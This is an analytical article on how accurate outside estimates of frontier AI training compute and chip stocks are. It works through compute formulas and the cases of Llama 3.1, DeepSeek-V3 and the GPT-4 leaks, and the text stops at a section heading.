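# The accuracy of open-source estimates of frontier AI training compute and chip stocks

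## What is being estimated, and what counts as a check

Open-source estimates of AI compute are figures that outsiders piece together from public evidence, including research papers, company accounts, building permits, satellite images, leaks and court records. Some estimate how much computation a developer used to train a particular model, and others how many AI chips a company or country holds. (The term "open source" comes from intelligence work, where it means a source anyone can consult, and is unrelated to open-source software.) Outsiders need such methods because the big AI laboratories generally keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

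The best-known public collection of estimates belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, whose database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, tracks the chip industry and publishes some of its findings. Think tanks that study export controls also produce estimates, as do a few independent analysts who post on forums such as LessWrong. Journalists supply many of the prices and shipment figures that all these groups use. Epoch AI lists the Stanford AI Index and the UK government among those who cite its work. The estimates also matter to lawmakers, because the EU and California have both passed laws that set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

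### Operations, speed and precision

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in the training that produced a model, excluding experiments and the later serving of users. Chip speed is measured in a unit that is easily confused with it, FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, whose peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

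No real training run keeps its chips at peak speed for a week, because they sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other machines. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at around 30 to 50 percent for large runs. At that utilisation, an A100 performs about 6 × 10¹⁹ to 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a week.

Epoch AI's treatment of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how an estimate comes together. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip, or one day by 2,500 of them. Epoch AI took the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, assumed a utilisation of 0.3, and multiplied:

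2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

If the true utilisation had been 0.5, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²², a modest change. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI trained the model with 16-bit numbers, and an error in that assumption can change the estimate more.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, and halving it usually doubles the chip's peak speed. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported the chip and the training time but not the precision or the chip features they used. Epoch AI thinks this missing information alone could change the compute estimate fourfold. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust its totals for precision. It counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so equal FLOP totals can represent quite different amounts of hardware.

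Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst, had guessed that Anthropic began training its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 8-bit precision, about 50,000 H100 chips' worth. In December 2026 Anthropic stated that most of its Claude models of that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov then revised the guess to 16-bit training on about 25,000 H100s' worth of hardware, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the statement. Half the chips at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations, so the correction was fourfold in FLOP but only twofold in hardware. Anyone scoring the original guess has to decide whether it was about FLOP or hardware.

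To count chips of different makes together, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on chips' on-paper specifications, and two fleets with the same total may do different amounts of work.

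### Runs, fleets, owners and tenants

Much apparent disagreement about compute comes from people measuring different things. Two people can honestly give different figures for the same model, depending on what they count as training. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and continues with later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model, usually added only about 1 percent. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data.

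A developer's total compute far exceeds the compute used in any one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving users. The rest went to research and development, where experiments used more compute than final training runs, at least in 2024. A fleet of a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, so the size of a fleet sets only a loose upper limit on the size of a run.

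Estimates of a company's chip stock also depend on whether rented chips are assigned to their owner or their user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, while Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) assigns them to the tenant, so adding figures from the two would count many chips twice. Google DeepMind's parent owns an enormous number of chips, but it also rents chips out and runs its own products on them, and nobody outside the company knows how much goes to each use. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind therefore ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

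The counts also differ because of timing. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Getting those servers to a data centre, installed and online can take weeks or months more. An estimate of chip stock, the number of chips held at a given date, will therefore be higher if it is based on sales than if it is based on the electricity a working site draws. OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a three-month lag puts the two counts about 30 percent apart even if neither contains an error.

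### Errors as factors

Large errors are better stated as factors than as percentages, because percentages make an overestimate look worse than an equally large underestimate. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an analyst estimated 3 × 10²⁵, the estimate is 200 percent too high. If the two numbers are swapped, it is 67 percent too low, although it is off by a factor of three in both cases. Researchers in neighbouring fields also state errors as factors. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training AI models, compared its estimates with the developers' own figures for 292 models and found about 74 percent within a factor of two and 82 percent within a factor of three. An average would have hidden that nearly a fifth of the estimates missed by more than a factor of three.

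A set of estimates can also go wrong in two ways. Spread means that some estimates are too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels when they are added up. If the estimates tend to miss in the same direction, they have a bias, which adding them doesn't remove. Errors canceled in Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips shipped outside China up to October 2025. Its model gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave 4 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, the model gave 2.54 million and Huang gave 3 million. Compared with Huang's figures, the Hopper estimate is about 8 percent high and the Blackwell estimate about 15 percent low, but the total is only 2 percent low. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude,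 which would be a bias.

Epoch AI gives each entry in its model database a grade. Each grade stands for a 90 percent interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

| Grade | True value lies within a factor of | Range around an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | about 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer gave the details, or left out only utilisation |
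| Likely | about 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Some details are ambiguous, such as precision |
| Speculative | about 31 | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ | Plausible ranges stand in for unreported hardware and training time, as with GPT-4 |

The factors apply in both directions, so a Speculative entry covers a range of nearly a thousand to one, and a true value inside that range is only weak evidence that the method is accurate. The grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a poor grade may overstate the doubt about compute. Epoch AI's staff assign grades by judging which details are missing, and only later disclosures can show whether nine true values in ten fall inside the stated ranges. Readers of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page may not realize that one Confident record in ten may be off by more than a factor of three, because the page describes these records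 simply as accurate within that factor.

Chip estimates have narrower ranges, mostly a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI gets them from Monte Carlo models, which draw a value for each uncertain input, such as the price of a chip, calculate the total, and repeat this many times. The range covers the middle 90 percent of the results. Epoch AI concedes that its ranges for the inputs involve some guesswork. Estimates can also share errors. If the figure for total Nvidia sales is too high, the figure for every company that buys from Nvidia probably is too.

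### What a check can prove

Testing an estimate requires ground truth, meaning a later figure from someone who knew the real value. Some of these figures are much stronger evidence than others, and they are ordered below by how serious the consequences of being wrong would be for the source.

Securities filings and detailed technical reports rank first, because executives face legal liability for false statements in a filing and a full technical report lets other researchers redo the arithmetic. But filings usually give amounts of money rather than numbers of chips. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from AI computing products in its fiscal year 2025, and converting that into a number of chips requires guessing at prices. Published FLOP figures may be rough too. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose about pretraining, reproduces the guidance of an academic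 scorecard that accepts one significant figure and allows the developer's own method to involve estimation. Rounding to one significant figure changes a number by a factor of 1.5 at most, which matters little compared with the grades above.

A company's public statement ranks next. The company risks its reputation, but it also chooses the words and units. Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Anyone who took it at face value would have judged Epoch AI's 2.54 million too low by a factor of 2.4, but on a like-for-like count it was too low by a factor of 1.2. McCandlish made Anthropic's statement of December 2026, and the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, repeated it in an essay the same day, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The statement gives only an upper limit for "most"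 of the year's Claude models and doesn't name them. Nesov pointed out that it could be true even if the largest Claude models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Sometimes a company corrects a writer directly. After the academic Ethan Mollick published an article in early 2025, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the note. It usefully concerns one named model, but it reached the public second-hand and again gives only an upper limit on compute. An unattributed leak may be much more exact and still be weaker evidence, because no one is accountable for it or available to explain what the number includes. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 rests on second-hand reporting of this kind.

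Agreement with a second analyst is the weakest check, because analysts read one another. Epoch AI relies heavily on what commercial researchers publish, and its figures for the Chinese chipmaker Huawei combine other people's estimates, so two matching numbers may come from a single source. Even a good check is weaker if the estimator has already seen the answer. Epoch AI raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure. A higher price means fewer chips for the same revenue, so the change moved its count towards Huang's 4 million, and the close match on Hopper chips is to that extent circular. An estimate published before the disclosure is a cleaner test.

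### Whose numbers come out

Ground truth is available mainly when developers choose to disclose it, and the developers who do are not typical. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only IBM and Writer, a maker of business software, disclosed the compute of their final training runs. The developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, were the least open about it.

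*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found the same pattern in a sample of 62 AI systems. All 35 systems with open weights, which anyone can download, had a figure for training compute, but only eight of the 27 closed systems did. For the other 19, the record contained neither an estimate nor a true value to test one against.

Accuracy scores are limited as evidence because developers that publish their compute tend to publish their architecture, data and hardware too, which makes their models easier to estimate. *Hugging Carbon* tries to address this by withholding details from its own method. With very little information left, 90 percent of the estimates stayed within about a factor of two. This suggests that the method can tolerate missing data, but the test cannot show how well it would work for a secretive laboratory that trains its models differently from the developers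 that disclose.

Corrections are a biased sample of errors because companies choose when to issue them. In both its note to Mollick and its December 2026 statement, Anthropic said that outsiders' figures were too high. A developer whose model had used more compute than people thought would have less reason to correct them, particularly when legal duties start at a fixed number of FLOP. The known errors may therefore include a larger share of overestimates than the unknown ones.

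## Counting operations from published model and hardware details

When a developer publishes enough about a model, outsiders can calculate its training compute either by counting the operations that the training required or by working out how many operations the chips performed. The European Commission (2025) describes the same two methods in its guidelines for developers who must estimate their own compute under the AI Act. For a few large models, outsiders can use both methods and compare the results.

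### The two formulas

Counting starts from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and from tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads. For each token, the model multiplies nearly every parameter by some input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

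training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in an ordinary "dense" model is all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. An analyst who put the larger number into the formula would overestimate the model's training compute by a factor of 18.

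The second method is the one that Epoch AI used for ImageGPT:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

When Epoch AI has enough detail to use either method, it prefers counting operations, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. Counting operations also doesn't require knowing which chips the developer used or at what precision they ran.

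The weak point in estimating compute from parameters and tokens is the token count. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can confirm the number of parameters. For example, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplies five numbers from DeepSeek-V3's configuration to get 653 billion parameters in the experts alone. But nothing in the released files shows how many tokens the model was trained on, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's figure. The hardware formula is a useful check on that figure.

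### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, in July 2024. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is weaker evidence of the estimate's accuracy than it seems, because Meta doesn't explain its figure and may well have used the same formula.

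The chip-hours are a more independent test. On the model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces, Meta gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the 405B model. According to Nvidia, the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation, the middle of the usual range, the result is:

30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

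That is 16 percent above the count. The two figures would agree at 35 percent utilisation, but Meta reported 38 to 43 percent. Lost time probably explains most of the difference. In one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and Meta says only that the share of time spent on useful training was "higher than 90%". If the model card's hours include the stoppages, 40 percent utilisation for 90 percent of the time averages 36 percent.

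An outsider with slightly worse information would have made a larger error. The model card also gives a total of 39.3 million hours for three models of different sizes, and using that figure by mistake would have raised the estimate by 27 percent. Meta's cluster contained about 24,000 H100s, but the run used at most 16,000 and sometimes only 8,000. Someone who knew only the cluster's size and the run's dates would have overestimated the chip-hours by at least 50 percent.

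### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the count is:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reports 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia made this version of the H100 to comply with US export rules. It has slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in the number formats that AI developers use for training. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which that peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. An outsider who knew this and assumed the usual 40 percent would have calculated:

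2.664 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 2.3 times the count. Even 30 percent utilisation, the bottom of the usual range, would give 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The two methods agree only if utilisation was 17 percent of the 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek's engineers describe several reasons why chip utilization was so low. They kept some parts of the model, including attention, in 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so the chips could not run at their 8-bit peak throughout. They also spread the experts across many machines, which required sending a lot of data between chips, and they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle this traffic.

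The run looks quite ordinary when measured against the 16-bit peak. At 40 percent of that peak, the chip-hours give 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 15 percent above the count and almost the same error as for Llama. This is only one run, but it suggests that analysts should assume a much lower utilisation of the 8-bit peak when a developer trains with 8-bit numbers, because switching to them doubles the peak speed without doubling the real speed.

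Epoch AI did a similar calculation in response to people who suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. It used the count of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to calculate utilisation, which came to 23 percent of the 8-bit peak. This percentage was too high because Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the slower plug-in-card version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, stated that the company used the faster SXM version. Epoch AI had not used the chip's speed to estimate the compute, so the mistake did not affect its FLOP figure.

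The arithmetic is also evidence against the suspicion. Chips running constantly at their full 8-bit speed would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours to perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times as many. The reported hours were more than enough to train a model of this size on this many tokens, although we can't tell from them how many chips DeepSeek owned.

Zhao and colleagues also published figures that can be used to check the count itself. They put training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, where the formula gives 222 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the outsiders' count was too low by a factor of 1.13. They also reported a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, the run would have taken 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which agrees with the technical report. Both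 documents come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows that its account is consistent but doesn't prove that it is true.

The possible answers for this one well-documented run are:

| Method | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Ratio to the simple count |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek's operations per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.13 |
| Chip-hours at 40% of 16-bit peak | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.15 |
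| Chip-hours at 43.7% of 16-bit peak, the higher of two figures from DeepSeek | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.26 |
| Chip-hours at 40% of 8-bit peak | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 |
| 6 × total parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 18 |

### Attention and embeddings

DeepSeek published two utilisation figures for the same run, 38.9 and 43.7 percent of the 16-bit peak, because engineers count attention operations in two ways. Attention is the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones in the text. These comparisons take operations but involve no parameters, so the formula leaves them out. Some engineers count only the comparisons the model uses, which gives 38.9 percent. Others count the full grid of token pairs, including the half the model never uses, which gives 43.7 percent.

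An analyst who multiplied the chip-hours by the higher figure would get a total 26 percent above the simple count without making an arithmetic error. The European Commission accepts developers' estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, and the treatment of attention could account for most of that margin.

The effect grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B and passages of 8,192 tokens, Nvidia's figure implies about 9 percent more operations than the formula gives. A late stage of Meta's training, about 800 billion tokens, used progressively longer passages of up to 131,072 tokens, a length at which attention takes more operations than the parameters do. If Meta had used the maximum length for the whole stage, attention would have added about 7 percent to the model's total compute. Meta doesn't make clear whether its 15.6 trillion tokens include these 800 billion. If they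 don't, the count is a further 5 percent too low.

The formula can also overcount. A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which takes no arithmetic, but the table's entries still count as parameters. The resulting error can be large in small models. Epoch AI counted the operations in the original transformer, a translation model that Google researchers published in 2017, layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸, or 36 percent more, because embeddings held nearly 30 percent of the model's 210 million parameters. In Llama 3.1 405B, the lookup table holds only about half a percent of the parameters, so analysts can ignore the error for models of that size.

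### Repeated data, failed runs and extra stages

Developers sometimes train a model on the same data more than once but report only the size of the dataset. The formula uses the number of tokens the model processed, so an analyst who didn't know that a model went through its data four times would underestimate its compute by a factor of four. The error would have been small for Llama, since Meta describes a dataset of about 15 trillion tokens and a training run of 15.6 trillion. It could be the largest error in the count for a model trained on a small dataset of carefully chosen text.

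Chips may also repeat calculations within a run, because engineers can save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The European Commission tells developers that they need not include this work. Utilisation figures like those Meta and DeepSeek publish also exclude it, so an analyst who combines them with chip-hours will not count it.

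Failed runs affect the hardware method more than the operation count. If a developer abandons a run halfway and starts again from the beginning, the chips work 1.5 times as long as the finished model required. An outsider who knows only when the cluster was busy will include the abandoned half-run. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, and Meta reported that its training never became unstable enough to need intervention. But DeepSeek's chip-hours exclude earlier research and trial runs, and a developer with more failures might not publish its chip-hours at all.

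Estimates can also omit training done after pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3, extending the model to longer texts and fine-tuning it took 124,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of the pretraining figure. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek did not at first disclose the cost, which Epoch AI estimated at about $1 million after guessing how many answers the model had generated at each step of training. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*.

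Epoch AI's estimate for this stage was therefore too high by a factor of 3.4. Because DeepSeek valued the training of V3 at $5.6 million, this error makes the estimated combined cost of V3 and R1 only about 12 percent too high. The error in the total would be much larger for a developer that spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

### Which models outsiders can still count

Developers of small open-weight models still commonly publish both parameter and training-token counts. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the formula to a range of these models, including IBM's Granite 4.0, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and two models that DatologyAI, a data-curation company, trained on 1 trillion tokens each. The estimate for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about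 36 times the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP estimated for DatologyAI's model of the same size.

The method works for a much smaller share of the largest models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It could estimate only seven from parameters and tokens, including Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. None of the seven came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI instead used the hardware method for GPT-4, with second-hand figures, and for several Claude and Gemini models it had neither the parameters and tokens nor the chip-hours.

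*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes estimating a closed model's parameter count from how many factual questions it answers correctly. Even if this works well, the formula also needs the number of training tokens, and parameter count is a poor guide to that because open models of the same size vary widely in how many tokens they were trained on. The method may also estimate the wrong parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model can store facts across all its experts but uses only a few of them for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used.

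The formula multiplies active parameters by tokens, so uncertainty about the two also compounds. If an analyst knows each only to within a factor of three, the compute estimate could be off by a factor of nine, though about five is more typical if the errors are independent. Either error is far larger than those from attention, embeddings or lost time in the Llama and DeepSeek calculations.

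## GPT-4 and the value of leaks and executive remarks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without publishing any of the numbers that the two formulas need. Its researchers certainly had them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how they predicted the full model's performance from small models trained in similar ways. But the report, as quoted on LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT 4*, contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or training data. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

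Outsiders have nevertheless settled on a figure of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute, and they now use it as a reference for other estimates. For example, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute, the site could complete only 11 or 12. Epoch AI also treats Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as similar to GPT-4 in training compute, so an error in the GPT-4 figure could spread to estimates of other companies' models.

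### What outsiders knew before the leak

SemiAnalysis published the most detailed account of GPT-4's training in July 2023. That account could serve as a check on Epoch AI's estimate if Epoch AI made the estimate earlier, but not if it took its figure from the account.

A forum post is strong evidence that Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute came before the SemiAnalysis report. In February 2023, Stephen McAleese forecast that GPT-4 would take 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using details of older models and scaling laws, the equations that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* (McAleese, 2023) compares this forecast with an Epoch AI estimate of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forum comments dated 17 March 2023 link to the retrospective, so it was online within three days of GPT-4's release and almost four months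 before the SemiAnalysis report.

The Epoch AI figure was probably in the original version of the post, although McAleese later edited it in response to a reader. McAleese used the estimated compute to calculate that GPT-4 had 300 to 500 billion parameters, and would probably have explained that result if SemiAnalysis had already reported 1.8 trillion. The post doesn't give Epoch AI's margin of error, so it doesn't show how confident Epoch AI was at the time.

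The public clues did support an estimate of roughly this size. Two commenters on McAleese's original forecast thought that OpenAI had probably used at least 15,000 GPUs. OpenAI had said that training ended in August 2022, and McAleese inferred from this that it had lasted four to seven months. If OpenAI used 15,000 A100s at 30 to 50 percent utilisation, training would have taken between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

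### The SemiAnalysis report

Rumours about GPT-4's design reached the public first. In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said the model consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI programming library PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same and that people were sharing such information privately.

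On 10 July Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, gave SemiAnalysis's subscribers a much fuller account, which they said came "from many sources". By the next day someone had copied the details to Twitter and Pastebin. One surviving copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, contains these figures:

| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion, including 16 experts of about 111 billion each |
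| Active parameters | About 280 billion: two experts plus about 55 billion shared parameters |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion, counting repeated data each time |
| Hardware | About 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days |
| Utilisation | About 32 to 36 percent |
| Training compute | About 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost | About $63 million, at $1 per chip-hour |

SemiAnalysis's sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters total 1.78 trillion, and Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion total 1.76 trillion. They were therefore probably describing the same design, with Hotz counting each pair of experts as one. They may have heard about it from the same people.

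### Redoing the arithmetic

With the shorter training time and the higher utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

25,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.36 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The longer time and the lower utilisation give almost the same total. So do the leaked parameters and tokens:

6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two methods' estimates differ by about 1 percent for GPT-4, compared with about 15 percent for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published far more. Such close agreement suggests that someone calculated one of the leaked inputs from the others.

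That input was probably utilisation. Two experts and the shared parameters add up to 277 billion active parameters, and training them on 13 trillion tokens takes 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.07 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and 6.74 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. Dividing the training compute by these totals gives 35.6 and 32.1 percent, which round to the ends of the leaked range. Someone who had seen OpenAI's own measurements would more likely have passed on a single value.

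If SemiAnalysis did calculate utilisation in this way, the hardware formula just returns the total that went into it. The implied utilisation is realistic, but any total between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ would put it in the usual range of 30 to 50 percent. If OpenAI had really used 18 trillion tokens, for example, utilisation would have been 44 to 49 percent. Carelessly invented numbers might well have implied an unrealistic utilisation, so the result is some evidence that the leak is genuine, but much weaker evidence that each number is right.

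The leaked total may also leave out part of the training. According to the copied text, OpenAI added image input after the main run by training on about 2 trillion more tokens. If the whole model processed those tokens, training compute rose by about 15 percent, to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Some of the smaller figures are inconsistent. A cost of $63 million at $1 per chip-hour implies 63 million chip-hours, or 105 days on 25,000 chips. The copy also gives 560 trillion operations for generating one token, though 280 billion parameters need only 560 billion. Neither error affects the total, but it's unclear from the copy whether SemiAnalysis or the copyist made them.

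### Whether the leak confirms Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's March 2023 estimate and the leaked total that SemiAnalysis published differ by only about 2 percent. An outsider guessing at chips and training time would normally miss by much more, so either Epoch AI was lucky or its estimate influenced SemiAnalysis's figure. Luck seems more likely, because the leaked total follows from parameter and token counts that nobody had published in March.

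The leak can't be used to check Epoch AI's current figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵. That figure is based on second-hand reports of the training hardware and duration, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods. Lee, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, the same range as in the leak. Epoch AI appears to have rebuilt its estimate from the leaked inputs, so comparing it with the leaked total would show only whether those inputs were multiplied correctly.

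Epoch AI's stated uncertainty is also hard to use. The guide grades the GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", which gives a range extending up to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching that total would have taken 25,000 A100s more than five years at 50 percent utilisation. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP instead grades the GPT-4 figure "Low-precision", a better grade than the "Speculative" it gives some other models.

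Other writers soon treated the estimate as fact. McAleese called Epoch AI's figure "the true value" and put it in a column headed "Reality". In October 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested that cloud companies' legal duties could start at the compute used for models like GPT-4, and cited McAleese's post. That same month, the forecasting site Metaculus resolved Tamay's (2022) question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* at 2.1 × 10²⁵, although OpenAI had disclosed no figure. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists 2.2 × 10²⁵ and credits another writer.

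Errors appeared as the number spread. KDnuggets (2023) wrongly described 2.1 × 10²⁵ as operations per second, which would have required millions of times more chips than OpenAI reportedly used. None of these sources had measured GPT-4's compute, though a reader who found the figure in all of them might think that several had.

### Huang's slide

At Nvidia's conference in March 2024, Jensen Huang showed a slide that mentioned a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many people took this to be GPT-4, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) describes. Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher who had been OpenAI's first intern, wrote that 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips could train "GPT-4-1.8T" in 90 days.

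Nvidia supplied the chips and may well have known the model's size. But the 1.8 trillion figure had been public for eight months, and Huang could have picked a familiar number to illustrate the new hardware. Even if he was confirming it, the figure counts total parameters, while the compute formula needs active ones. Using 1.8 trillion in the formula with 13 trillion tokens would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 6.5 times the leaked total.

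Fan's remark is closer to a statement about compute. For 2,000 chips to perform 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, each would have to sustain about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Fan didn't give a precision or utilisation, so we can't work out what total he assumed.

### Altman's hundred million dollars

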